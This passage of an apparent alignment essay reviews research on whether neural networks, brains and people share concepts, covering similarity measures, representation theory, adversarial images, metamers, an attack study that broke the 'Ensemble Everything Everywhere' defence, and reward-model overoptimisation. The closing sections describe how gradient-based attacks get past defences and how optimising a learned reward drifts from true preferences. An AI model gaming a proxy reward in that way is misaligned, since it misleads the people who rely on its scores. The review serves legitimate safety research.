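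Whether better networks rank as more brain-like also depends on the measure and the recordings. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) tested 135 networks on monkey IT neurons and found that networks that classified ImageNet photographs better predicted the neurons worse. Shen and colleagues found the opposite trend for the same kind of ability in vision models. The 2023 study used regression on individual recording sites, whereas Shen and colleagues used CKA on human scans, where each region covers a large area. Either difference could explain the conflict, and nobody seems to have run both measures on both kinds of data for the same networks.

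In 2024, a team that included Christopher Cueva tested similarity measures by gradually adjusting artificial data to resemble neural recordings from five experiments on nonhuman primates. With regression and CKA, the artificial data could score high while still lacking the information the animals needed for their task. This is a serious problem for inferring shared concepts from CKA scores, because one system can lack a concept without much effect on the score. Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of vectors after rotating one to fit the other, behaved differently.

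One response is to use stricter conversions between network and brain. Pairing neurons one to one is too strict, because even two animals of the same species do not have matching neurons. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) therefore uses the kind of conversion that maps one animal's responses onto another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should behave like the animal and that its activity should differ from a brain's no more than brains differ from one another. This is a sensible target, but the mouse example shows that a model can come close to it under regression for the wrong reasons, so the test's reliability depends on the conversion used.

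Another response is to compare the brain with features extracted from a network instead of with its individual neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break up the activity of vision networks into features, which predicted voxels in one person's visual cortex better than the original neurons did. The paper argues that the features are closer to what the brain uses, since the autoencoders had no access to brain data. But an autoencoder usually produces more features than the network has neurons, so Schaeffer's objection about dimensions could also apply.

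### Networks that match for the wrong reasons

Bowers and colleagues (2023) argue that networks can predict brain data well and still fail to explain the results of psychological experiments, a further criticism that applies whichever measure is used. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites them and describes the extent of the match between networks and brains as controversial.

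Such failures can happen because many properties occur together in ordinary photographs. One system might recognise animals by their outline and another by the texture of their skin. Nearly every photograph of an elephant shows both an elephant's outline and its skin, so both systems would group elephants together. RSA would then score the systems as very similar, and regression could predict one from the other. A psychologist could tell them apart with a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Brain scores, however, come almost entirely from natural pictures, in which outline and texture match.

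For many purposes, it is enough that a network shares most of people's concepts, even if it doesn't match people in artificial cases. The difference matters in the vault, because a perfect fake is like a picture whose outline and texture disagree. Research on controlling neurons points to a similar gap. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that networks that accurately predict the responses of visual neurons vary dramatically in how well researchers can use them to design pictures that drive those neurons. Evidently, a network that predicts responses to natural pictures won't necessarily succeed with designed ones.

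Fitting can also hide differences between networks. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human fMRI responses to 62 pictures of objects. Once trained and fitted to the brain data, all nine predicted the responses well. This could be evidence of convergence, or the test could be too easy to show which of them works like the brain.

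### Which object is the odd one out

Similarity judgements allow a more direct comparison of concepts than brain scans do, because people give the answers themselves. In the usual task, a person sees three objects and picks the one that differs most from the other two. A model can do the same task by answering a question or by comparing its vectors for the objects.

Researchers can work out which properties lie behind the choices. They give each object a short list of scores, one for each property, and calculate the similarity of two objects by multiplying their matching scores and adding the products. The chance that objects i and j are the pair left after the odd one out has gone is

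P(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)),

where s is the similarity and k is the third object. They then look for the scores that best predict the choices. Suppose the objects are a ladybird, a strawberry and a dog, and the only properties are being an animal and being red. The person scores animals 1.5 and red things 1, while a model does the reverse.

| Odd one out | Pair left over | Chance for the person | Chance for the model |
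|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | Ladybird and dog (both animals) | 72% | 21% |
| Dog | Ladybird and strawberry (both red) | 21% | 72% |
| Ladybird | Strawberry and dog | 8% | 8% |

A person and a model can have the same two concepts and still usually disagree about similarity because the model gives more weight to colour. Such disagreement therefore does not necessarily mean that either lacks a concept.

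Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Du and colleagues (2025) analysed 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early Google model that accepts pictures and text. For each group, 66 properties were enough to describe the choices. Many of the models' properties were easy to interpret, such as being related to animals or having a fine-grained pattern. The models' properties aligned strongly with the human ones, and also with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and to places.

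Networks trained only on images seem to differ more from people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler et al., 2025) applied the same kind of analysis to an image network. The network used both visual and semantic properties, but unlike people it relied mainly on the visual ones. This difference, which is similar to the one in the table, could lead to bad judgements in new cases, such as grouping a toy gun with real guns because they look alike.

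For safety, a model that gives a concept a different weight than people do is much less worrying than one that lacks the concept. If the model already represents "animal", people can look for that concept and use it, as they could with the furry direction in network B. But the method finds only properties that affect choices among the 1,854 items tested. These were all objects, so the results do not test concepts such as consent, honesty or correction, on which Yudkowsky expects people and AIs to agree least. The method also measures how similar things are judged to be, not where a concept ends. A person and a model could both judge a diamond and a glass copy to be similar and still disagree about whether the copy counts as a diamond.

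### How much detail a brain scan can show

The fMRI scans in the Natural Scenes Dataset are among the more detailed available for human brains. *Visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (2022) reports a voxel size of 1.8 millimetres and a new image of the brain every 1.6 seconds. Each voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. MEG follows activity over milliseconds but locates it less precisely. Raugel and colleagues warn that both methods record the combined activity of large populations of neurons and may miss finer mechanisms.

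This limits which concepts a scan can separate. Suppose that in one voxel 1,000 neurons respond to real diamonds and another 1,000, mixed in among them, respond to glass copies. The voxel's signal would be the same for both stones. The brain distinguishes them but the scan does not, so a network that also distinguishes them would match the scan no better than one that does not. The 630-model study averages over areas much larger than a voxel, which loses more detail. Its scores can show that a network and a brain both separate faces from landscapes, but they are too coarse to show whether both count the same stones as diamonds.

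Electrodes record much finer detail, but researchers mostly use them in monkeys, which presumably have no concept of money or a promise. The most precise evidence is therefore about vision in another species, and the evidence about human concepts is less precise. *Do deep neural networks have brain like representations*, a LessWrong review of this research, discusses whether similarity between brains and networks could make ontology identification easier. The review was published "despite the absence of strong conclusions".

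Even with better scanners, a reporter trained to match human brain activity would learn to report what the person believes, which would make it a human simulator. Brain data can help people find the concept "diamond" inside an AI, at least in situations that people understand. But when a perfect fake has fooled the person watching the vault, the brain data contains the same mistake.

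## Whether convergence comes from the world or from shared training conditions

Vision networks, language models and, to some degree, brains sort everyday things in similar ways. This may be because the world has that structure, or because their training has so much in common.

### Why many tasks might leave few solutions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes three pressures that would make networks more alike as they grow. The first is the number of tasks. A network that only has to tell ships from dogs could use how blue the picture is, but one that also has to name breeds and judge distances could not. Each new task or training example rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that handles many tasks.

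The second pressure is size. If one representation is best, a larger network is more likely to be able to produce it, while two small networks may learn different approximations of it. The third is simplicity. A very large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits, even when developers add no penalty for complexity. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

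These pressures produce agreement about the world only if the tasks and data represent it fairly, and people choose both. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that a design's success depends partly on which computer chips are available. Both influences could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence were possible.

### Similarity as co-occurrence

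Huh and colleagues also worked out what networks would converge to in an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of events, each producing an observation such as an image or a word. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish real pairs of observations, which occurred close together in time, from pairs matched at random. It gives each observation a vector, and the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is its estimate of the log odds that the pair is real.

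Let P(a, b) be the probability that a real pair consists of a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be how often each occurs overall. If a share p of the pairs are real, the learner meets a and b as a real pair at the rate pP(a, b) and as a random pair at the rate (1 − p)P(a)P(b). The best possible estimate is the logarithm of the ratio between these rates:

f(a)·f(b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + ln[p / (1 − p)].

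The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if less often. The second term is the same for every pair.

For example, suppose a world contains only flashes of light, of which 40 per cent are red, 20 per cent orange and 40 per cent blue.

| Pair | Share of real pairs | Share expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
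|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.28 | 0.16 | 1.75 | 0.56 |
| Orange, orange | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Blue, blue | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Red, orange | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Orange, blue | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Red, blue | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.125 | −2.08 |

The shares for mixed pairs count only one order, so "red, orange" and "orange, red" each have a share of 0.10. If 73 per cent of the pairs shown are real, the constant is 1, and the learner should give red and orange a similarity of 1.22, and red and blue a similarity of −1.08.

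This calculation does not depend on whether the observations are pixels or words. If every event has exactly one image and one word, an image learner and a text learner will arrive at the same similarities. Their vectors can then differ only by a rotation or reflection, as in the toy networks A and B.

The team tested the idea on real colours. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours that lay within four pixels of one another in small photographs, calculated the PMI of each pair, and arranged the colours so that pairs with high PMI were close together. The result roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. The arrangement of 20 colour words in language models also roughly matched the map, repeating an earlier finding by Abdou and colleagues.

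### Where the idealised result fails

Real observations rarely match events one to one. The web page for *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives the example of the word "apple", which does not reveal whether the fruit is red or green. In the world of coloured lights, suppose writers use the single word "warm" for both red and orange. The PMI in the text would then be 0.44 between "warm" and itself and −1.79 between "warm" and "blue". The text learner could not separate red from orange, but the image learner still would. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases the information shared by the two kinds of input limits how far agreement can rise.

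The result also requires that vectors with the right similarities exist. If two events never occur together, their PMI is minus infinity, and no finite vectors can produce it. The proof avoids this by assuming a sufficiently smooth world, in which no pair is too rare and every event is much more likely than usual to occur near a repeat of itself. PMI also describes only pairs, without regard to order, so it is not enough to establish that one event causes another.

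PMI depends on how often things occur together in the data, which is the most important limitation for shared concepts. If someone recorded the same lights from a spot where blue was much more common, the probabilities in the table would change, and so could the similarities. The result explains why learners agree if they receive the same statistics in different forms, but it does not show that learners with different records of the same world would agree. Ramidi and Scharp accept that separately trained systems share a structure, but deny that this structure must be a fundamental level of reality. It might come instead from the methods that produce the vectors, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth.

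### What matching predictions guarantee

A different line of theory, called identifiability, asks how far a model's predictions determine what is inside it. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks that give each input x a vector f(x) with M entries and each possible output y a vector g(y), and then predict

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

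where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form, as do many image classifiers. When one compares two outputs, the sum cancels:

ln[p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).

Each log odds is a weighted sum of the entries of f(x). M different pairs of outputs give M such equations, which is enough to solve for f(x). If a second network makes exactly the same predictions, its vector f′(x) satisfies M equations with the same log odds, so f′(x) = Af(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

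This works only if the output vectors differ in enough directions, which requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, where M is the number of entries in each vector. Language models easily meet the condition. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, and its vectors have far fewer entries. Marconato and colleagues later dropped the condition and proved a weaker relation between the two networks.

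The theorem allows any invertible linear map, so the stretched network C counts as equivalent to A. Roeder and colleagues found that real networks came closer to this relation with more data, larger size and longer training. But the theorem covers only the last layer before the output, and only networks that make the same predictions, so it does not apply to networks that learned to predict different things, such as text and photographs.

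Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that the guarantee of similar representations can fail when two networks' predictions are only nearly the same. They measured the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal.

| Label | Network 1 | Network 2 |
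|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.999899 | 0.999899 |
| Ship | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Horse | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

The KL divergence between the two networks' predictions is only about 0.0005, but one network assigns a ship 100 times the probability of a horse and the other assigns the reverse ratio. These ratios determine the representation, so the two networks may arrange trucks, ships and horses very differently.

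Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks can produce nearly identical outputs from very different representations. They built the second network by rearranging the first one's clusters of inputs in a way no linear map could undo, while keeping each cluster close to the vector for its correct label. They then made the label vectors longer, which put more of the probability on the correct label. In a simulation, the KL divergence between the networks' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between their representations, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001.

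They saw a similar rearrangement in practice when they trained the same image classifier twice. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The networks performed almost equally well, but the correlation after linear matching was only 0.55. This result supports the theorem less than it seems to, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. The networks also had only two dimensions in which to arrange ten classes.

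Closeness on a stricter measure, which gives weight to differences in the probabilities of unlikely answers, can still guarantee similar representations. If two networks are within a distance ε on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each representation vector. Since dissimilarity never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), or 0.0005 for vectors with 1,000 entries. The trained classifiers were too far apart for the bound to apply.

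In a simple artificial task, wider networks came closer on the strict measure and had more similar representations. Larger size may therefore produce some of the similarity that the theory does not guarantee. But good performance alone is weak evidence of shared concepts, because a network's score usually depends very little on tiny probabilities, such as the chance that a flawless-looking diamond is a fake.

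### Changing the data, the objective or the architecture

Few experiments vary one training condition and hold the rest fixed. One of the cleanest, by Raugel and colleagues, found that training on ordinary photographs made networks more brain-like than training on satellite or microscope images. The best evidence on the effect of the objective (what training rewards) comes from comparing existing models.

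Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 collections of images, including flowers, aircraft and medical scans. For each collection, they calculated the CKA of every pair of models, then checked whether the pairs most alike on one collection were also most alike on another. The correlation between collections averaged 0.76.

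The consistency depended most on the training objective. The pattern of similarities was most stable for networks that learned from unlabelled images and least stable for networks that learned to assign labels. Networks trained to match images with text resembled one another most. Size mattered less, and architecture hardly mattered.

However, the models' training objectives were confounded with their training data. For example, only the image–text models were trained on the largest collections, and every model trained on one large set of labelled photographs was a classifier. The amount of data seemed to matter little among models trained on large and varied data, but less varied data did change the results.

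The study also complicates the argument from many tasks. When two models both performed well on a dataset of one kind of thing, such as flowers, they nearly always had similar representations. But many pairs that performed well on ImageNet, whose categories are much more varied, were not very similar. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more background clues, which give models more ways to classify them correctly. Performing well on a broad test therefore does not by itself require networks to reach the same solution.

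### Molecules and materials

Scientific models extend the question beyond everyday photographs and text. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of which represent molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, and others as the positions of its atoms in space. The main measure was a version of CKA that counts only inputs that are close neighbours in both models.

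Models that read molecules as strings and models that read atomic positions had more similar representations than the best pairs of vision and language networks. This fits the PMI argument's condition that both inputs carry the same information, because the small molecules tested were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string left out little about the positions. General-purpose language models given the strings matched the position models about as well as the specialised string models did.

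Among materials models too, the better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. MACE-OFF was an exception. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation had little in common with those of the other strong models. On a broader chemical test, it did much worse than the model that the others resembled most.

On familiar materials, the training data mattered more than the architecture. For instance, two models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than two with the same architecture trained on different datasets. Training could also substitute for architectural features. Some Orb V3 models were trained with a penalty that encouraged them to treat rotated copies of a structure consistently. These models came to resemble others that have this symmetry built in, but Orb V3 models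 trained without the penalty did not.

The pattern reversed when Edamadaka and colleagues gave the materials models large molecules unlike anything in their training. Nearly all the models predicted badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information and now grouped by architecture. The models no longer represented much of what distinguishes one large molecule from another. Agreement between models can therefore mean either that they have found something real or that they lack the same information.

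The convergence on familiar materials is good evidence that networks can form similar representations of things people cannot see, but weaker evidence that the world alone causes the similarity. Many of the models were trained on overlapping datasets, and most of the energies in those datasets came from physicists' calculations that used closely related approximations. Some of the similarity could come from those approximations.

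### Galaxies through two telescopes

Astronomy offers a check that depends less on how people divide up the world, because *The Platonic Universe* (2025) could compare networks' representations with physical properties of the objects. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) applied 36 pretrained models to observations of the same galaxies from different instruments. It compared Subaru telescope images with images from other telescopes, including the James Webb Space Telescope, and with spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength.

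In all 139 comparisons, at least one layer placed the same galaxies near one another in both sets of observations more often than chance would predict. The team corrected for searching over layers, as in the permutation test described earlier. Larger models did not show more agreement, which counts against the idea that size drives convergence, at least for these data. The agreement also remained after the team removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so it must depend largely on other properties.

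Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light. Linear readouts trained to estimate it from a model's representations of one telescope's images had an average R² of 0.50 on other images from the same telescope. On the other telescope's images, every readout did worse than guessing the average redshift, with a median R² of −1.43.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find a concept in one setting and use it unchanged in another. But it does not show that the concept was missing, because a new readout could estimate redshift from the second telescope's images too. The failure resembles what happened when network A's "furry" weights were applied to network B's vectors. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately did not convert between the two sets of representations, and they note that earlier work improved transfer between surveys by adding a conversion.

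They also tried choosing layers by how well each layer matched the same galaxy across instruments, without using any physical measurements. In all eight tests, the chosen layer predicted properties such as size and colour worse than a layer chosen for that purpose. The layer where networks agree most could therefore be the wrong place to look for an unfamiliar concept.

### Unfamiliar concepts in chess and orbits

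None of these tests examines whether people can understand a concept that a machine formed first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice. They extracted concepts from the program and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

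Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people lack but can learn. Wentworth would predict this. It is also some evidence against the fear that a concept from outside human culture must be impossible for people to understand.

The experiment included only four players, all among the best in the world at the game. AlphaZero also had the same board, rules and goal as its human students, so Kulveit could attribute the result to those shared conditions. The experiment could test only the concepts that the method extracted, and AlphaZero might have others that no one could find or learn.

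In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits of planets around stars. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers tested whether it had also learned something like Newton's explanation of why planets move as they do.

They tested this by training the model further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets. A model that already represented orbits in Newton's terms should learn forces quickly and correctly, but this one predicted them poorly. The law of gravity its predictions implied looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed with the data the team used.

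A more general version of the test used the board game Othello, where two different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If a model represents the position, then after learning a few arbitrary labels for positions it should give both sequences the same label. Across many sets of random labels, the model tended to group sequences by which moves were legal next rather than by position.

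The orbit model may not have needed to represent forces. Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from geometric patterns before Newton explained them, and the argument that training on many tasks drives convergence implies that a single task leaves many adequate solutions. Wentworth also expects convergence only from systems with fairly general abilities. However, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that forces did not appear even after training on 20 billion tokens, for reasons that remained unclear.

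The chess and orbit examples suggest that people who look inside a successful system for a concept they lack might find either a compact idea that an expert can learn from examples, or a collection of rules of thumb that work in familiar cases but do not form a single idea. Accurate predictions do not distinguish the two, and the materials models suggest that agreement with other systems may not either. Vafa and colleagues offer a better check, which is to see what the system does with a small amount of data on a new problem. However, their test compares a model with an account of the world that people already have, and no such account exists for a concept no one has yet formed.

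## Whether agreement survives unusual inputs and strong optimisation

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from ordinary inputs such as photographs, captions and sentences. A system that searches many options for the best one picks whichever it scores highest. That option is not a typical input, and it may score highest because the system has misjudged it. Two concepts that agree on almost all inputs may therefore still lead to different choices.

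### A search through 10,000 plans

Suppose an AI planner has to make money without endangering anyone, and its concept of "safe" matches the human one on 99.9 per cent of plans. For simplicity, suppose it classes every plan as safe, but one in a thousand is actually dangerous. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of no mistakes in 10,000 plans is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. The planner will almost certainly class at least one dangerous plan as safe, and on average it will do so ten times.

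Misreading a few plans may do little harm. If the misread plans are no more profitable than the others, the planner has only a one in a thousand chance of choosing one. But dangerous plans are often more profitable, because they avoid the cost of being safe. The table assumes that profits follow a bell curve and that exactly ten of the 10,000 plans are misread.

| How much more profitable misread plans are, on average | Chance that the most profitable plan is a misread one |
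|---|---|
| No more profitable | 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 31% |
| 3 standard deviations | 86% |

The problem gets worse as the planner considers more plans, even if its concept stays exactly as accurate. When the advantage is three standard deviations, a planner that considered only 100 plans would choose a misread plan about one time in fifteen.

The example is simplified. If all the mistakes came from one flaw, a planner might miss every misread plan or find many of them together. The 99.9 per cent would probably come from tests on ordinary plans, and the concept could be less accurate on strange ones. To keep the chance of misreading even one of the 10,000 plans below 10 per cent, the concept would have to be right about 99.999 per cent of the time.

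In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument about objectives that score an agent by the outcomes it brings about. They show that, under conditions they consider natural, virtually any such objective leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Restricting the planner to 100 plans is a crude way to do this.

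### Images that fool several networks

Such exceptions exist in real image classifiers. An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network classifies it wrongly. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's output and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer. In a common test, no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

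*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) suggests that training gives a network a classification rule that agrees with human vision in most cases but not in all. Ordinary tests measure whether the two agree in most cases, but testing whether they agree in all cases requires actively looking for exceptions.

Adversarial images also transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture, even one trained on different images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this happens because photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right label very well but that people do not use. Networks trained only for accuracy learn these patterns, and different networks learn similar ones.

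For example, suppose a network has to tell dogs from cats using two measurements, one of a visible feature such as ear shape and one of a faint pattern in the pixels.

| Measurement | Average dog | Average cat | Standard deviation | Accuracy on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 1 | −1 | 1 | 84% |
| Faint | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 98% |

The most accurate weighted sum adds 40 times the faint measurement to the visible one, and a positive score means "dog". The average dog measures 1 on the visible and 0.1 on the faint, so it scores 1 + 4 = 5. If an attacker lowers its faint measurement by 0.2, the score falls to 1 − 4 = −3, and the network calls it a cat. Lowering the visible measurement by 0.2 would cover only a tenth of the gap between dogs and cats on that measurement.

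Ilyas and colleagues define this distinction precisely. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for input x. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each input. In the example, a change of 0.2 lowers the average from 1 to 0.8 for the visible feature and from 0.1 to −0.1 for the faint one.

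To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues altered and relabelled the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

1. They assigned each class a new label, so that, for instance, all the dogs might become "cats".
2. They changed each picture slightly until a trained network gave it the new label. To a person, it still showed the original animal or object.
3. They trained a new network on these pictures with the new labels, which all looked wrong to people.
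4. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new network was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. If it had relied on what people see, it would have learned to call dogs "cats" and got nearly everything wrong. With randomly chosen new labels, accuracy rose to 63 per cent. Ordinary training gave 95 per cent.

They then trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial images made for the original network, as one would expect if shared faint patterns cause the transfer.

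Networks can therefore converge on patterns that humans don't share. Of Wentworth's three claims, convergence would hold for these patterns, but human-compatibility would fail. This also makes it less reassuring to check one network with another, since both may rely on the same pattern.

The same networks also use visible features, so the finding doesn't show that they lack human concepts. The training and test photographs came from the same collection, so the faint patterns might reflect how people took or processed those pictures rather than anything fundamental about dogs and cats.

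People can pick up some of what computers respond to in adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people did much better than chance at guessing which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. Some adversarial images, though, may exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights instead of patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for this possibility, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such images "adversarial bugs".

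### Inputs that a network treats as the same

Adversarial images reveal small changes that matter to a network but not to people, and metamers can reveal large changes for which the reverse is true. The term "metamer" comes from research on perception, where it refers to physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look identical because they produce the same response in the eye.

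In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks by adjusting random noise until it produced almost the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural picture did. They kept a metamer only if this match was far closer than the match between random pairs of pictures, and if the network gave the metamer and the original picture the same label. Participants then chose which of 16 categories each metamer belonged to.

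People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, which closely resembled the original pictures. Recognition fell for metamers from later layers and was near chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened in all ten standard vision networks tested, five of which had trained on larger datasets. It also happened in networks that learned without labels and in networks that recognise spoken words. Training on pictures designed to make a network rely on shape instead of texture did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

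A late layer can represent a photograph of a dog and a patch of noise in nearly the same way, and no ordinary collection of photographs would reveal it. This is a stronger form of disagreement than a low similarity score. An optimiser searching for a "dog" could in principle select the noise.

Networks usually could not recognise each other's late-layer metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. This complicates the idea that networks become more like each other and less like us. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of these blind spots are specific to one network. A second network could therefore be a useful check against such errors, even though it may share the first one's reliance on faint patterns.

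The team considered whether people might also have private blind spots. Nobody can make metamers for an individual person, because that would require access to everything the person's brain represents. But some changes in design or training greatly reduced the blind spots in networks, which suggests that a recognition system doesn't need to have them.

One of those changes was adversarial training, in which a network learns to correctly classify adversarial images generated during training. It made metamers much easier for people and other networks to recognise, while adding random noise of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures.

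Resistance to adversarial images did not explain the improvement by itself, since in a larger set of adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. A network's brain score also poorly predicted how recognisable its metamers were. The small rise in brain scores with model size that Raugel's team found is therefore weak evidence about whether larger networks have fewer blind spots of this kind.

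### Looking at several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring networks closer to human vision by changing their input. People recognise an object from a stream of views, some sharp and some blurred, as their eyes move, whereas a standard classifier receives a single sharp picture. The researchers gave their classifiers four versions of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and added random noise, small shifts and slight changes in colour and contrast.

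Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the activity in the middle layers still mostly indicates a dog. They therefore trained a separate classifier on each of several layers and combined the predictions using a rule called CrossMax, which discounts any layer that is unusually confident. For each class, it takes, for example, the third-highest score instead of the average, so an attacker cannot succeed by fooling a single layer.

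They reported that their best classifier without adversarial training correctly classified about 72 per cent of attacked pictures in CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. These results were comparable to the best specialised defences. The attacks also tended to make changes that people could understand. For example, one attack turned a cloud into a mountain by giving it a dark outline and using its white areas as snow. This fitted the convergent abstraction hypothesis, since it suggested that human-like visual concepts depend on the right architecture.

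*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the defence was much weaker than it had seemed. The original tests used attacks that follow the slope of the network's output to find a damaging change to the input. The defence's random alterations and CrossMax rule made this slope jagged and misleading, a problem called gradient masking, so the attacks missed damaging changes that still existed.

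Zhang and colleagues therefore designed their attack on a version of the network that averaged its layers' predictions, then used the resulting images to attack the original network. They also averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

| Share of pictures classified correctly | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| The standard set of attacks | 62% | 48% |
| The strongest attacks by Zhang and colleagues | 11% | 14% |

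These figures come from 100 test pictures and a version of the classifier trained with the public code, which is why the defence starts from 62 per cent on CIFAR-10 instead of 72. An earlier report by some of the same team had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the bug, and the table gives the corrected results.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a network is not necessarily robust just because attacks on it typically look meaningful to people, contrary to a proposal by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. Some of their successful attacks changed pictures in ways that were easy to interpret, but others did not, and an attacker needs only one that works. They still see value in the multi-resolution approach for visualising what a network has learned and generating images from it.

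The evidence supports a weaker claim than the convergent abstraction hypothesis. Architecture can make some of a network's visual concepts look more human, but this doesn't show whether those concepts hold up under strong optimisation. The first round of attacks also made networks seem more robust than they were, so any measured level of agreement under attack holds only for the attacks tried so far.

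### Optimising a learned reward

Developers of language models use a process much like the search through plans. They train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's scores are close to human preferences but don't match them exactly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised answers for the small model's score and checked how the large model rated them. Both scores rose at first, but past a certain point the small model's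 score kept rising while the large model's fell.

One method was to generate n answers and keep the one the small model rated best. The true score, meaning the large model's rating, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here d is the square root of a KL divergence, and it measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally produce. The constant α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, it peaks at 1 when picking from about 150 answers and falls to 0.81 when picking from 10,000.

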